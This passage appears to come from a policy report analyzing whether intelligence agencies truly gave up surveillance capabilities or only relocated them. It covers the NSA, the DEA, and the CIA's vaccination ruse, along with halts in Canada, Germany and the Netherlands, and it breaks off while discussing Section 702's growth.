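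Alexander said the NSA "started that debate" itself. The agency's review began early in 2011 and the senators pressed it through much of that year, so it is unclear from the published record who acted first. The senators clearly made it harder for the agency to keep claiming the program was valuable without evidence. But they could not have forced it to stop, because they were two members of a committee, bound by secrecy, and the FISA court was still approving the collection. They did not say in 2013 whether they knew what had replaced the program.

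### "Gentlemen do not read each other's mail"

The most famous American example of restraint in intelligence is much older and involves the Cipher Bureau, which its chief, Herbert Yardley, later called the American Black Chamber. Starting in 1919, the State and War Departments funded the bureau's work breaking foreign governments' codes. During the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, the bureau read Japan's instructions to its delegates, so American negotiators knew that Japan would accept a smaller fleet than it was demanding.

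Henry Stimson became secretary of state in March 1929. When he learned what the Bureau did, he withdrew his department's funding, which made up most of the Bureau's budget, and the Bureau closed that October. He explained the decision with the line "Gentlemen do not read each other's mail" in his 1948 memoir with McGeorge Bundy.

The Bureau depended on telegraph companies that secretly let it copy foreign governments' messages, and its legal position was weak. The Radio Act of 1912 penalized operators who disclosed messages without a demand from a court or other competent authority, and the Radio Act of 1927 tightened the rules on intercepting radio messages and passing them on. People could disagree about how far these laws applied to the Bureau's telegrams, and the Bureau's secrecy kept the question out of court. The companies had also become reluctant to help, so by 1929 the Bureau had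 much less to read.

Stimson's objection seems to have been sincere, but it applied only to his own department. In the spring of 1929 the Army was already moving responsibility for codebreaking to its Signal Corps. In 1930 it set up the Signal Intelligence Service under William Friedman, who took over the Bureau's files. The Navy had its own codebreakers throughout.

The government did lose some intelligence for a while. Friedman began with a handful of staff, who spent their first years largely in training, and the Army did not regularly read Japan's diplomatic messages again until the mid-1930s. In 1940 his unit broke Japan's main diplomatic cipher machine, and Stimson, by then secretary of war, read the results.

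The State Department gave up codebreaking on principle, but the government moved the work to another office, which caused a gap of several years. Accounts that stop in October 1929 leave out this move, so they make the decision look like a much larger sacrifice than it was.

### Buying what a court order would otherwise supply

Government agencies can now buy some data they once had to collect. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to advertising companies, and data brokers gather and sell this information. In 2018, the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter* that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Several agencies have concluded that the ruling does not cover data that anyone can buy.

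In March 2023, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the bureau had once bought location data derived from internet advertising for a national security pilot project, but was not currently doing so. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which had used such data to look for illegal border crossings, said that year that it would not use it after September. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported in September that CBP, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service had bought the data without completing the privacy reviews the law required. ICE at first resisted a recommendation to pause its use of the data, but said in early 2024 that it had stopped.

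Other agencies continued to buy data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data in bulk and kept Americans' records in a separate database, which its staff needed special permission to search. In letters that Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it bought records of internet traffic, including traffic between computers inside the United States. Such records show which machines connected, when, and how much data they exchanged. The NSA said it used them for cybersecurity and did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States.

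These purchases differ from the email program in scope and purpose, and the data does not show who wrote to whom. But 12 years after the NSA closed an archive of domestic internet metadata, it was buying a different kind of domestic internet metadata from companies.

The halts of 2023 did not last everywhere, and the clearest evidence of a return concerns ICE and the FBI, not CBP. The news site 404 Media reported in the fall of 2025 that ICE was buying access to a tool that draws on the locations of hundreds of millions of phones. In March 2026 Wyden asked Wray's successor, Kash Patel, to commit the FBI to not buying Americans' location data. Patel declined, and said that the bureau did buy commercially available information and had got valuable intelligence from it.

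Neither agency needed a new law or a court's approval to start again. Wray had described what the FBI was doing at the time and made no promise about the future. An agency that stops buying data has little to dismantle and needs only a contract to resume, because the broker keeps collecting. The NSA, by contrast, would have needed new equipment to revive its call-records program after 2019.

### A test for relocation

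To tell whether an agency has forgone a capability or only relocated it, an outsider can take five steps:

1. **Describe what the agency could learn, without naming the program or the law.** "Which Americans a suspect's contacts write to" is a capability. "Bulk collection under FISA court orders" is only one way to get it.
2. **List the other ways to learn it.** These include other legal powers, other agencies, allied governments and commercial sellers.
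3. **Check whether any of them grew shortly before or after the halt.** The NSA opened its foreign data to wider use about a year before it closed the email program, and the Army was reorganizing its codebreaking in the months when Stimson cut off the Cipher Bureau.
4. **Estimate what the agency can no longer learn, or can learn only later or at greater cost.** Only this part is forgone.
5. **Read the promise closely.** A promise not to hold a kind of data, whatever its source, rules out relocation. A promise about one program does not.

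By this test, the NSA mostly moved its email metadata collection to other sources and gave up only an unknown share of purely domestic records. By contrast, when the call-records program ended in 2019, the NSA lost automatic access to second-hop records, and no other source is known to have replaced it. The agency largely gave up this capability, though it had found little use for it.

The second and third steps depend on information that agencies usually keep secret. When officials confirmed in 2013 that the email program had ended, the inspector general's report was still classified, and an outsider could easily have thought the agency was showing restraint. The best public clue was a senior official's remark to the Washington Post: "I'm not going to say we're not collecting any internet metadata."

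## Programs stopped for fear of exposure or harm to others

On 5 August 2013, two months after the leak about the NSA's phone program, the Justice Department told the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to suspend its own similar program. No judge had ruled against the program, both the DEA and the FBI wanted to keep it, and the public did not learn of it for another 17 months. Also in August 2013, the director of the CIA ordered his agency to stop using vaccination programs for spying. In January 2014, President Obama limited eavesdropping on allied leaders. In all three cases, the problem was what happened, or might happen, when other people found out.

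### The DEA's records of calls abroad

The DEA relied on a drug law that lets it subpoena records "relevant or material" to a drug investigation without asking a court. According to the Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019), Attorney General William Barr approved the program in January 1992, and the DEA served the first subpoenas in 1993. They demanded records of every call a phone company carried from the United States to countries that the DEA had linked to drugs, at first one country and eventually scores. The records contained much the same metadata as the NSA's, and the DEA deleted them after two years.

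Before anyone could search for a phone number, investigators needed a reasonable suspicion connecting it to an active case. The NSA used a similar standard, but in the DEA's case nobody outside the agency checked whether searches met the standard. The DEA told Congress in 2007 that it kept detailed records so that its searches could be audited, but it never audited them. It also ran searches for cases with no known connection to drugs, including one about the trade embargo on Iran.

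The DEA program's legality was doubtful, and officials made little effort to settle the question. In 1999 the FBI's top lawyer called it "legally defensible" but "founded on uncertain legal ground". The DEA had one of its lawyers write a memo to "act as a counter", but the memo did not address the most awkward court decisions. The agency paid the phone companies for their help and never planned to take one to court for refusing, so a judge was unlikely to examine the subpoenas.

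In 2005 the DEA proposed using the same kind of subpoena to collect another type of record in bulk. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Criminal Division objected because they feared that public disclosure "could have a negative if not devastating effect" on the agency's other projects, even if the courts upheld the subpoenas. One of them warned that Congress might cut back the DEA's subpoena power, as it had done to the tax authorities in the 1970s. The DEA got the information another way. It kept the phone program, although officials knew eight years before Edward Snowden's leak that exposure might harm the agency's other work.

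Shortly after the leak, senior DEA managers met to discuss what it meant for their own bulk collection. In July they met Attorney General Eric Holder and his deputy, James Cole, and the suspension followed. The inspector general's office found no written record of who made the decision or why. DEA witnesses believed the decision came from the deputy attorney general's office. The inspectors inferred that the reasons probably included the controversy over the NSA's program and doubts about the DEA's legal authority.

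Reporters were also close to exposing the program. On the day it was suspended, Reuters reported that the DEA unit that vetted requests for the phone data was teaching agents to hide where their leads had come from.

On 25 September, the DEA asked to restart the program. It argued that without the data it could see far fewer links between traffickers' American cells and their leaders abroad, and the FBI wrote in support. In March 2014 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch authoritative legal advice, sent the DEA more than 30 questions, including what "relevant or material" meant. The DEA replied that it would need "a couple of months" to review the case law, then withdrew its request in August.

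By then the DEA was instead sending phone companies batches of numbers tied to particular investigations, and the companies searched their own records. The NSA's dissenters had proposed something similar in 2009. The DEA lost its archive but could still trace a suspect's calls. It gave the Justice Department examples of links it would have missed, but the published review does not count how many investigations suffered.

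The halt seems to have lasted. Government officials said under oath that they had taken the database offline in August 2013 and deleted it by January 2015, though they kept the results of some past searches. EFF, a digital-rights group that represented Human Rights Watch in a lawsuit over the program, obtained these statements. But the Justice Department's inspector general noted in 2019 that no formal rule barred the DEA from starting a similar program. The deputy attorney general's office replied that it had no plans to do so and would require a written legal analysis first.

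A smaller DEA program stopped at about the same time because one official would not sign the paperwork. Since 2008 the agency had subpoenaed sellers of one product for the details of everyone who bought it. The government has blacked out the product's name. Managers credited the program with 131 arrests and $48 million in seized cash, although those totals included another operation's results. In the summer of 2013 Kevin Carter, a new manager in the Washington field office, received a stack of these subpoenas and learned that they were not tied to any specific case. Carter signed that batch and refused the next. The inspector general's office was already asking questions, and the FBI had declined to take part in a joint project using the data. The following spring, a DEA lawyer warned the acting chief of operations about the legal risks and the political mood after the NSA revelations. The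 chief still favored continuing, but the national program never restarted.

### Angela Merkel's phone

On 23 October 2013 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called President Obama after the magazine *Der Spiegel* found evidence that American intelligence had targeted her cellphone. Obama's spokesman said that the United States "is not monitoring and will not monitor" her communications, but did not say whether it had done so in the past.

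The next day the *Guardian* published an NSA memo from 2006, leaked by Snowden. An American official had given the agency 200 phone numbers, including those of 35 unnamed world leaders. The NSA staff who wrote the memo noted that the numbers had produced "little reportable intelligence".

American law allowed the NSA to spy on foreign leaders. Executive Order 12333 covers collection on foreign governments, and the Fourth Amendment does not protect a foreign leader abroad. But exposure hurt the United States diplomatically and commercially. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, called off a state visit to Washington over reports that the NSA had read her messages. In December 2013 Brazil chose Sweden's Saab over Boeing for a $4.5 billion order of fighter jets, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA affair had ruined Boeing's chances.

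The White House made the decision to stop. Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that October that the White House had learned of the monitoring only that summer, through an internal review, and had then ended some of it, including the monitoring of Merkel. If their account is right, the White House acted before *Der Spiegel* published its story but after Snowden had taken the documents.

Obama announced the general policy in a speech on 17 January 2014 (White House, *President Obama Speaks on U.S. Intelligence Programs*, 2014). The agencies would not monitor the heads of state and government of close friends and allies unless there was a "compelling national security purpose". The exceptions were wide. The government did not publish the list of protected leaders, the promise did not cover their ministers and advisers, and Obama said the agencies would keep gathering information about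 other governments' intentions.

The evidence on whether the limits held is thin and comes mostly from leaks:

- In February 2014 the German newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* quoted an unnamed NSA employee who said that the agency had stepped up its monitoring of other senior German officials because it could no longer listen to Merkel directly.
- In December 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Obama had used the exception to keep watching Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The NSA had also left its hacking tools inside some allied networks and only switched off the collection, so a later president could quickly resume it.
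- In 2022 President Biden replaced most of Obama's accompanying directive, but kept its section on reviewing sensitive collection and a classified annex.
- Pentagon documents leaked in 2023 appeared to draw on intercepted conversations between senior aides to South Korea's president about supplying shells to Ukraine. South Korean officials disputed their accuracy.
- In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Trump administration had told the agencies to learn more about Greenland's independence movement and about people there and in Denmark who supported American aims. The article did not show that they were monitoring Denmark's prime minister.

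None of this shows that the NSA resumed monitoring Merkel's own phone before she left office in 2021. But aides usually know what a leader is thinking, so an agency that can still listen to them may lose little by leaving the leader's phone alone. The limits shortened the list of targets, but the equipment needed to expand it again apparently stayed in place.

### The CIA and vaccination

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the town, hoping to get DNA from children in the house. By most accounts it got none. American forces killed bin Laden on 2 May, and the *Guardian* exposed the ruse in July.

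The Pakistani Taliban used the story to discredit vaccinators. In June 2012 a militant commander in North Waziristan banned polio vaccination there, demanding an end to American drone strikes and citing Afridi as proof that health workers could be spies. That December gunmen killed nine vaccination workers within a few days.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), by the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, gives the best estimate of the harm. They compared children who were due for vaccines before and after the disclosure, in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. They expected the Taliban's message to carry more weight where that support was stronger. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent in districts with strong support, relative to districts with weak support. The range covers vaccines against several diseases, including polio and measles.

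Comparing districts removes changes that affected the whole country equally, and trust may have fallen everywhere, so the comparison cannot give a national total. The estimate also combines the effect of the news with that of the Taliban's propaganda about it. Polio case counts are a poorer guide. Pakistan recorded 198 cases in 2011, 58 in 2012 and 306 in 2014. Many of the later cases came from areas where militants had kept vaccinators out, but the drone strikes and the fighting also helped keep them out.

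In January 2013 the deans of 12 American public health schools wrote to Obama to protest. Lisa Monaco, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, replied in May 2014 that the CIA's director, John Brennan, had ordered the agency in August 2013 to make no operational use of vaccination programs or their workers anywhere in the world. She added that the agency would not use genetic material obtained through such programs.

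No law or court required the CIA to stop using vaccination programs as cover, so its decision comes closer to restraint than most of the NSA's. But the CIA gave up little. The method had apparently failed in the only publicly known case, and once that case was reported, anyone hiding from the agency had reason to turn vaccinators away.

The pledge could help vaccinators only if people heard about it and believed it, but the White House did not make it public for nine months. Parents in Waziristan had no way to check it. No breach has come to light since, but a later director could withdraw Brennan's order, which binds only the CIA. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the American military had begun a secret social media campaign in 2020 to discredit China's COVID-19 vaccine in the Philippines. The order did not apply, because the Pentagon ran the campaign and did not use vaccination as cover. The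 campaign still risked the same harm, since people who distrust one vaccine may refuse others.

### The expected cost of exposure

Running a secret program carries a risk of exposure that appears in no budget. The expected damage is the chance that the program becomes public multiplied by the damage if it does. Suppose a program is worth 5 units a year to an agency after its running costs, and exposure would do 100 units of damage. If officials put the chance of exposure at 2 percent a year, the expected damage is 2 units a year and they keep the program. If a leak elsewhere makes them raise their estimate to 10 percent, the expected damage rises to 10 units and they should stop, even though the program itself has not changed, but they would still continue a program worth 30 units a year.

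One leak can lead officials to think that every secret program is more likely to be exposed. Snowden had copied documents about many programs, and for months officials could not be sure what he had. They also learned from the leak how the public would react, so they may have raised their estimate of the damage exposure would do. The White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities*, which Obama issued in January 2014, warned that possible disclosure of such activities posed "multiple risks".

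The DEA's phone program fits this argument best, because neither its value nor the law is known to have changed that summer. Its legal weakness is part of the same explanation, because the doubts that officials had tolerated since 1999 became more dangerous once a lawsuit was likely.

Stopping the DEA program early limited the damage when the government disclosed it in a court filing in January 2015. That May, the appeals court that ruled against the NSA's phone program remarked that the DEA program might have needed a similarly broad reading of the law, but it did not rule on the DEA program, partly because that program had ended. Human Rights Watch dropped its lawsuit after the government stated under oath that the collection had stopped.

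Most of the damage from monitoring Merkel's phone and from the vaccination ruse was already done when the government promised to give up these methods. Exposure had also made both methods less useful, since the targets now knew about them. An agency loses less by giving up a method after it is exposed than before, so its promise is weaker evidence of how it would treat a method that is still secret.

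The calculation also depends on whose losses officials count. They have reason to worry about lawsuits, budget cuts and angry allies, because these can hurt their own agency. Children in Pakistan who missed their vaccines had no way to hurt the CIA. A planner in 2011 could have judged the chance of exposure correctly and still approved the vaccination ruse, because most of the damage would fall on other people.

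Agencies can also respond to a higher risk without stopping a program. They can make exposure less likely, as General Keith Alexander tried to do in August 2013 when he announced that the NSA would cut about 90 percent of its system administrator jobs, the kind Snowden had held. Or they can redesign the program so exposure would do less harm, as the DEA did when it left the call records with the phone companies.

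That may be why another program, Hemisphere, lasted so long. AT&T, which carries calls for many other companies, searched billions of its own call records for the DEA and other agencies, for payment and without a court order. It could trace a target's contacts and their contacts. The *New York Times* exposed the program in September 2013, but the government kept funding it for about another decade. The Intercept's *DEA Insiders Warned About Legality of Phone Tracking Program* (2025) reports that the government told Senator Ron Wyden's office it had stopped only in September 2024. The Justice Department had defended Hemisphere as little different from an ordinary subpoena to a phone company. Critics pointed out that it was much faster and reached further, but each request concerned a particular investigation and the archive belonged to AT&T, which made Hemisphere easier to defend than the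 DEA's own archive would have been.

### Do secrets last less long?

Peter Swire, a member of Obama's review group, argued in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) that agencies used to keeping secrets for 25 years or more should now expect exposure much sooner. He gave several reasons. One person can now copy an enormous archive and publish it worldwide. Agencies depend on technical staff and contractors, some of whom come from a culture that distrusts secrecy. Private companies own much of the network that agencies tap, and may have commercial reasons to reveal what they find.

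Even a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of exposure stays the same each year, the chance that a program is still secret is:

| Yearly chance of exposure | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95 percent | 90 percent | 78 percent |
| 5 percent | 77 percent | 60 percent | 28 percent |
| 10 percent | 59 percent | 35 percent | 7 percent |

An official who expects to leave in three years may ignore most of this risk, because a successor will probably have to deal with any scandal.

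Later events support Swire. Outsiders published some of the NSA's hacking tools in 2016 and some of the CIA's in 2017, and Pentagon documents leaked in 2023. But nobody can calculate the average life of a secret, because the data leave out the secrets that agencies have kept. The DEA ran its phone program for 20 years without the public finding out, even though it needed help from several companies and shared the results with other agencies. Leaks also lead agencies to tighten security, which could make later secrets last longer.

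### The front-page test

In its December 2013 report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, the review group advised officials not to run a secret program if they could not persuade Americans, after a leak, that it was necessary and wise. It also advised against collection when a foreign government's likely reaction would outweigh the value of the information. Before spying on an allied leader, officials were to ask, among other things, whether the leader might be deceiving the United States, whether they could get the information from another source, and what would happen if the leader or the country's citizens found out.

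The rule makes officials consider exposure before they start, when stopping is still easy. It would probably have ruled out monitoring Merkel, if her phone yielded as little intelligence as the 2006 memo suggests such numbers did. The rule is harder to apply to the other cases.

In the spring of 2011, many Americans would probably have approved of a vaccination ruse to find bin Laden. The worst reaction came from militants and frightened parents in Pakistan, but the rule requires officials to consider only American opinion and foreign governments. They could have applied it honestly and still approved the plan. To protect vaccinators, the rule would have to require officials to consider how a program would look to the people it could hurt.

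The officials who apply the test are often the people who believe in the program. Alexander was willing to defend the NSA's phone archive in public and might have expected to win the argument. The code-breaker who warned him in 2009 that it would cause a scandal made a better prediction but had no power to stop the program. An outside reviewer with access to the secret could make the test more reliable, though the judges who approved the phone archive had that access and were asked only whether it was legal.

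Public opinion also changes. A program that seems excessive in a quiet year can seem sensible the week after an attack. Officials know that a newspaper could expose a program they continue, but it could also report that they missed a plot because they had stopped collecting. The test gives them little help in choosing between these risks.

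## Halts in Canada, Germany and the Netherlands

Canada's signals intelligence agency stopped giving its allies certain kinds of metadata in 2014 and did not formally resume until 2023. Germany's foreign intelligence service stopped part of its work for the NSA in May 2015 and restarted it about eight months later. The Dutch services gained the power to intercept cable traffic in bulk in 2018 and barely used it for more than five years. None of these agencies is known to have decided, as the NSA did about its call-records program, that the data was worth too little.

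### Canada: a fault in the masking

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) intercepts foreign communications for the Canadian government. The law forbids it to target Canadians or anyone in Canada, but it picks up some of their data because foreign and Canadian traffic use the same networks. CSE shares intelligence with its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand). An automated process was supposed to mask anything that could identify a Canadian, such as a phone number or an email address, before CSE passed on metadata.

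CSE itself discovered that the process was not masking everything it should. CSE dates the discovery to 2014, though a news report two years later put it in 2013. The agency suspended the sharing and told the defence minister, the privacy commissioner and the CSE Commissioner, its outside reviewer. The CSE Commissioner, a retired judge named Jean-Pierre Plouffe, was already examining how the agency used metadata.

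Besides a software bug, Plouffe found that the masking system was decentralized and lacked proper controls or records. His summary, the Office of the CSE Commissioner's *Highlights of Reviews and Reports Submitted to the Minister in 2014—2015*, also mentions that CSE had suspended some work with metadata about Canadians after a review in 2008, then changed its rules and started again.

The public learned of the fault on 28 January 2016, when the government tabled Plouffe's annual report in Parliament. In it, Plouffe said only that the incidents raised legal questions. But in a statement that day, *Commissioner Plouffe's report is tabled in Parliament* (Office of the CSE Commissioner, 2016), he concluded that CSE had broken the National Defence Act and the Privacy Act. He believed the agency had not meant to, but said it had failed to act with due diligence. *CSE Commissioner* (2016), from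 the specialist blog Lux Ex Umbra, pointed out that for nearly 20 years officials had answered questions about CSE by saying that the commissioner had always found it in compliance with the law.

Canadian law allowed CSE to share metadata as long as it protected Canadians' privacy. CSE had broken the law by failing to do so before it suspended the sharing. Nobody is known to have ordered it to stop, but once it knew about the fault, it could not have gone on sharing the same data without knowingly defying the minister's directive. It suspended only the sharing and went on collecting and using the metadata.

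The agency's chief and the defence minister promised not to resume until they had effective protections in place. CSE eventually replaced the old method, instead of repairing it, with "query-in-place", in which the database stays with CSE and an analyst at an allied agency requests specific data. The analyst must name the target, describe the information sought and explain its intelligence value, and may not direct the request at a Canadian or anyone in Canada. The analyst first has to take a course and pass a test on the Canadian rules. The NSA's dissenters had proposed a similar arrangement for phone records in 2009.

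CSE consulted the privacy commissioner's office, which made six recommendations, all about explaining the plan more clearly. CSE's own assessment, *Sharing metadata with the Five Eyes cryptologic community*, rated the remaining privacy risk as low to moderate.

CSE counted no privacy incidents during a pilot that ran from November 2021 to December 2022. In January 2023, the agency told its allies that the new method was standard. It told the public in an annual report published on 29 June, according to CSE's *Communications Security Establishment releases Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023). By then, allied analysts had probably been querying Canadian metadata for about 19 months.

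The allies remained interested in the data in the meantime. Defence minister Anita Anand told Global News (*Canada's cyber intelligence agency logged 137 'privacy incidents' in 2022*) that threats from China and Russia made it "very important" to share intelligence within the alliance. She promised that any sharing would be legal.

### Germany: selectors without reasons

At Bad Aibling in Bavaria, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), Germany's foreign intelligence service, intercepts foreign communications, many of them from the Middle East and Afghanistan. The NSA sent the BND selectors, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and the BND searched the traffic for them and passed on the results. The phone numbers came with a short explanation of why the NSA wanted them. The email addresses and other internet selectors had explanations too, but for technical reasons only NSA staff could see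 them, so the BND searched for these selectors without knowing why the NSA wanted them.

The BND tried to filter out German targets but made much less effort to exclude other Europeans. This came to light through a parliamentary inquiry. In March 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks, the Bundestag set up a committee to investigate the NSA's spying and German agencies' part in it. The committee's requests for evidence led the BND to review what the NSA had asked for. In April 2015 the press reported that the BND had helped the Americans spy on European politicians and companies for more than a decade.

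The news embarrassed Chancellor Angela Merkel, whose office oversees the BND and who had complained to President Obama about the NSA's interest in her phone. In one poll, 62 percent of Germans thought the affair threatened her credibility, according to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News. The BND and the chancellor's office agreed to require the NSA to justify every internet selector, as it already did for phone and fax numbers. The NSA declined, and in early May the BND stopped sending it the results of internet surveillance from Bad Aibling, The Register (2015) reported. The new requirement did not affect phone surveillance.

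Members of the inquiry wanted to see the selectors that the BND had rejected. The government refused, because the list belonged partly to the Americans, and appointed a retired judge, Kurt Graulich, to read it for them. Graulich's report to the Bundestag lists interviews with BND staff, the chancellor's office and people in parliament, but none with the NSA. He concluded that the NSA had broken its agreement with Germany by asking for European targets. The Federal Constitutional Court later upheld the government's refusal, so the committee had to rely on Graulich's reading of the central evidence.

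On 8 January 2016 German newspapers reported that the joint internet surveillance had resumed, according to DW's *Germany, US restart joint spying service* (2016). Fitsanakis (2016), summarizing the account in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, wrote that the chancellor's office had told the BND to restore the NSA's access to raw intelligence from the station and to invite it to suggest targets. According to a later description of the BND's database, the NSA's internet selectors "initially" had no explanations, which suggests that the Americans eventually supplied them. If they did, the halt got the BND the explanations it had previously requested without success.

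The legal basis for this work was thin. When the BND intercepted foreigners' communications with each other, it relied on a general clause in the law that set up the service. In June 2016 the federal government published a bill to spell out the BND's powers, partly to give the agency's own staff legal certainty (Bundesregierung, 2016).

Germany's data protection commissioner took a harsher view, considering any results from the unexplained selectors unlawful because the BND could not judge whether it needed them. On that view, the BND had no right to the collection it gave up in 2015, and it legally needed the NSA's reasons, which were not just a courtesy between partners. Inspectors from the commissioner's office had visited Bad Aibling after the Snowden leaks. In secret findings later published by Meister, a journalist at the news site netzpolitik.org, they accused the BND of breaking the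 law dozens of times.

Parliament passed the government's bill that autumn. In May 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that the law violated the constitution, which the judges said also protects foreigners abroad from German surveillance. Reporters Without Borders, which had helped bring the case, told Fortune (2020) that the court was "putting a stop to the escalating surveillance practices of the BND". But the judges accepted that this kind of surveillance could be lawful with better safeguards, and they left the old rules in force until the end of 2021 so that the BND could continue while parliament wrote new ones.

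### The Netherlands: a power that was hard to use

The Netherlands has a civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and a military one, the MIVD. A 2002 law allowed them to intercept radio and satellite traffic in bulk, but not traffic on cables, which by then carried most communications. An act passed in 2017 extended this power to cables. Critics called it a "dragnet". In an advisory referendum on 21 March 2018, six weeks before the act took effect, 49.4 percent of voters rejected it and 46.5 percent supported it.

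The government kept the act but made promises about its use. The services would make their interception "as targeted as possible". In the coming years, they would almost certainly not use it to study traffic that began and ended in the Netherlands, except for cyber defense. They would filter out traffic from services such as Netflix and Spotify. They could keep the data for one year, renewable up to a total of three, instead of three years from the start.

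Each interception also needed two approvals. The responsible minister had to agree, and then an independent board, the TIB, had to find the minister's decision lawful before the services could go ahead. A separate oversight committee, the CTIVD, afterwards reviewed how the services had acted.

The services first asked to intercept every available channel on certain cable routes. The TIB refused because the plan was neither proportionate nor as targeted as possible. CTIVD's *Toezichtsrapport over de inzet van kabelinterceptie door de AIVD en de MIVD* (2022), a review of the act's first three years, explains why the services had trouble meeting that standard. A cable contains many fibers, each of which can carry dozens of channels, and internet traffic takes whichever route is cheapest or fastest at the time. To show that a channel was worth intercepting, the services needed to know what was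 on it. The cable companies could not tell them enough, and the services could not find out without intercepting the channel.

The services settled on "snapshots", in which the TIB let them record selected channels for up to two hours a day to find out which ones might be useful. Only designated staff could study the recordings, the intelligence teams could not use them, and the services had to delete them within a year. But the 2017 act did not mention snapshots, so the services had to justify each one under the rules for full interception. Those rules required them to show that a snapshot was well targeted, even though its purpose was to find out which channels to target.

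The services and their ministers complained that the system was slow and used up staff, and auditors partly agreed. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Operational effectiveness of the AIVD and MIVD under pressure* (2021) found that the new safeguards left the services with less time for investigations, and that the government had given too little thought to how the services would carry out the act. The CTIVD also thought the targeting rule did not suit snapshots and recommended a separate legal basis for them. It said politicians had given the public the wrong idea of cable interception, which always collects mostly the data of people the services will never investigate.

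But the services had caused some of their own difficulties. The CTIVD found that their leaders had put operations ahead of compliance. The services had not kept logs that would let anyone check whether staff followed the rules, and they had not properly tested their technical systems. Some snapshot data had become available to intelligence teams, although the services had promised in their applications that it would not. They later improved their controls, but the TIB still rejected most of their plans.

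CTIVD's letter *Uitkomsten monitoring kabelinterceptie* (2024), published in January, covers the previous 14 months. The services were intercepting cable traffic on a single theme, mainly to look for known threats, although the government had wanted the power above all to discover unknown ones. Ministers had approved several requests to expand the work, but the TIB had ruled nearly all of them unlawful. It objected to the lack of targeting and to plans to share snapshots with foreign agencies for technical cooperation.

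The services kept trying to use the power during these years, so the small amount of interception was not due to restraint. They did not have permission to carry out the plans that were rejected. Anyone who looked only at the statute and the amount of interception could easily have thought that the services were holding back.

### The law that loosened the conditions

The Dutch Senate approved a temporary act in March 2024, and it took effect on 1 July. Its purpose was to let the services act faster against countries with offensive cyber programs, such as China, Russia and Iran, according to a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), as the Senate is known. For investigations of those countries, the act made several changes:

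- The services could explore cable traffic under an explicit legal power, without having to meet the targeting rule.
- For some other methods, the CTIVD's supervision during an operation replaced part of the TIB's check beforehand. The CTIVD could now order the services to stop.
- Ministers could appeal to the country's highest administrative court against either body's decisions.

Because of rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, the act also added a requirement that the services get the TIB's approval to follow a person's communications metadata and location in real time.

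Even then the services could not use all of their new powers. Problems with its premises kept the CTIVD from fully supervising the act until October 2025, and the TIB would not approve operations that nobody could supervise. In the Dutch government's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), a review sent to parliament that December, ministers said that cable interception had improved the services' view of hostile states. They based this on interviews inside the services, and admitted that it was too early to tell whether the act had achieved its aims. They also wanted a legal deadline for the TIB's decisions, because it had sometimes taken more than four weeks to decide on a request.

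The ministers also proposed to drop a promise from 2018 to filter out streaming and download traffic. The temporary act had already removed this duty, but only for the investigations it covered. Running two collection systems side by side proved unworkable, and the ministers said that hostile states and jihadists could use streaming and download services too. Under their proposal, the filtering would end for every investigation after a debate in parliament, and irrelevant data would be deleted at a later stage instead. How well the intelligence services sort what they collect therefore matters more. A review summarized in CTIVD's *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens* found that the intelligence services used key terms inconsistently and lacked some of the checks needed to ensure their filters worked.

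The temporary act expires in mid-2028, but the government plans to use its provisions as the starting point for a new permanent law.

### Why these halts were temporary

A technical fault stopped CSE's sharing, a partner's conduct stopped part of the BND's work, and the burden of getting approval kept the Dutch services from using most of a power they had wanted for years. Problems like these can stop collection that a statute allows, even when the agency still values the data. The governments still wanted the data, so they worked on the obstacles. Canada built a safer way to share, the NSA apparently began to give its reasons, and the Dutch parliament changed the law.

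An agency that stops collection for such a reason does not always resume it. The NSA is not known to have restarted "about" collection under Section 702, but it had less reason to do so because it kept collecting the upstream messages it valued most.

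## Why other programs survived the same pressures

By 2015 the bulk phone-records program had produced little, the NSA had broken the program's rules, Edward Snowden had exposed it, and the law behind it was about to expire. Section 702 has had the last three problems, and the NSA still collects under it. Those three problems therefore can't fully explain why the phone-records program ended, and the programs that survived are as important to the explanation as those that closed.

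### What Section 702 produces

In July 2014, six months after PCLOB recommended closing the phone archive, the same five members published a review of Section 702. They again studied classified accounts of individual cases. In about 30, information from Section 702 had first alerted the agencies to an unknown terrorist or plot, and in about 20 more it had helped an existing investigation. The phone records had arguably identified one unknown suspect across the 12 cases reviewed. The board judged the core of the Section 702 program lawful and valuable, and recommended changes rather than closure.

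The same people reviewed both programs in much the same way, so the contrast probably reflects differences between the programs rather than the board's sympathies. Section 702 lets an analyst read what a chosen foreigner writes, while the phone archive showed only who had called whom, and most of those people were of no interest. Section 702 also covers email and other online messages, so it kept its value as people made fewer phone calls.

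The program has grown since the leak. Officials estimated that it had 89,138 targets in 2013. By 2025 the estimate was almost four times as high, at 349,823, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

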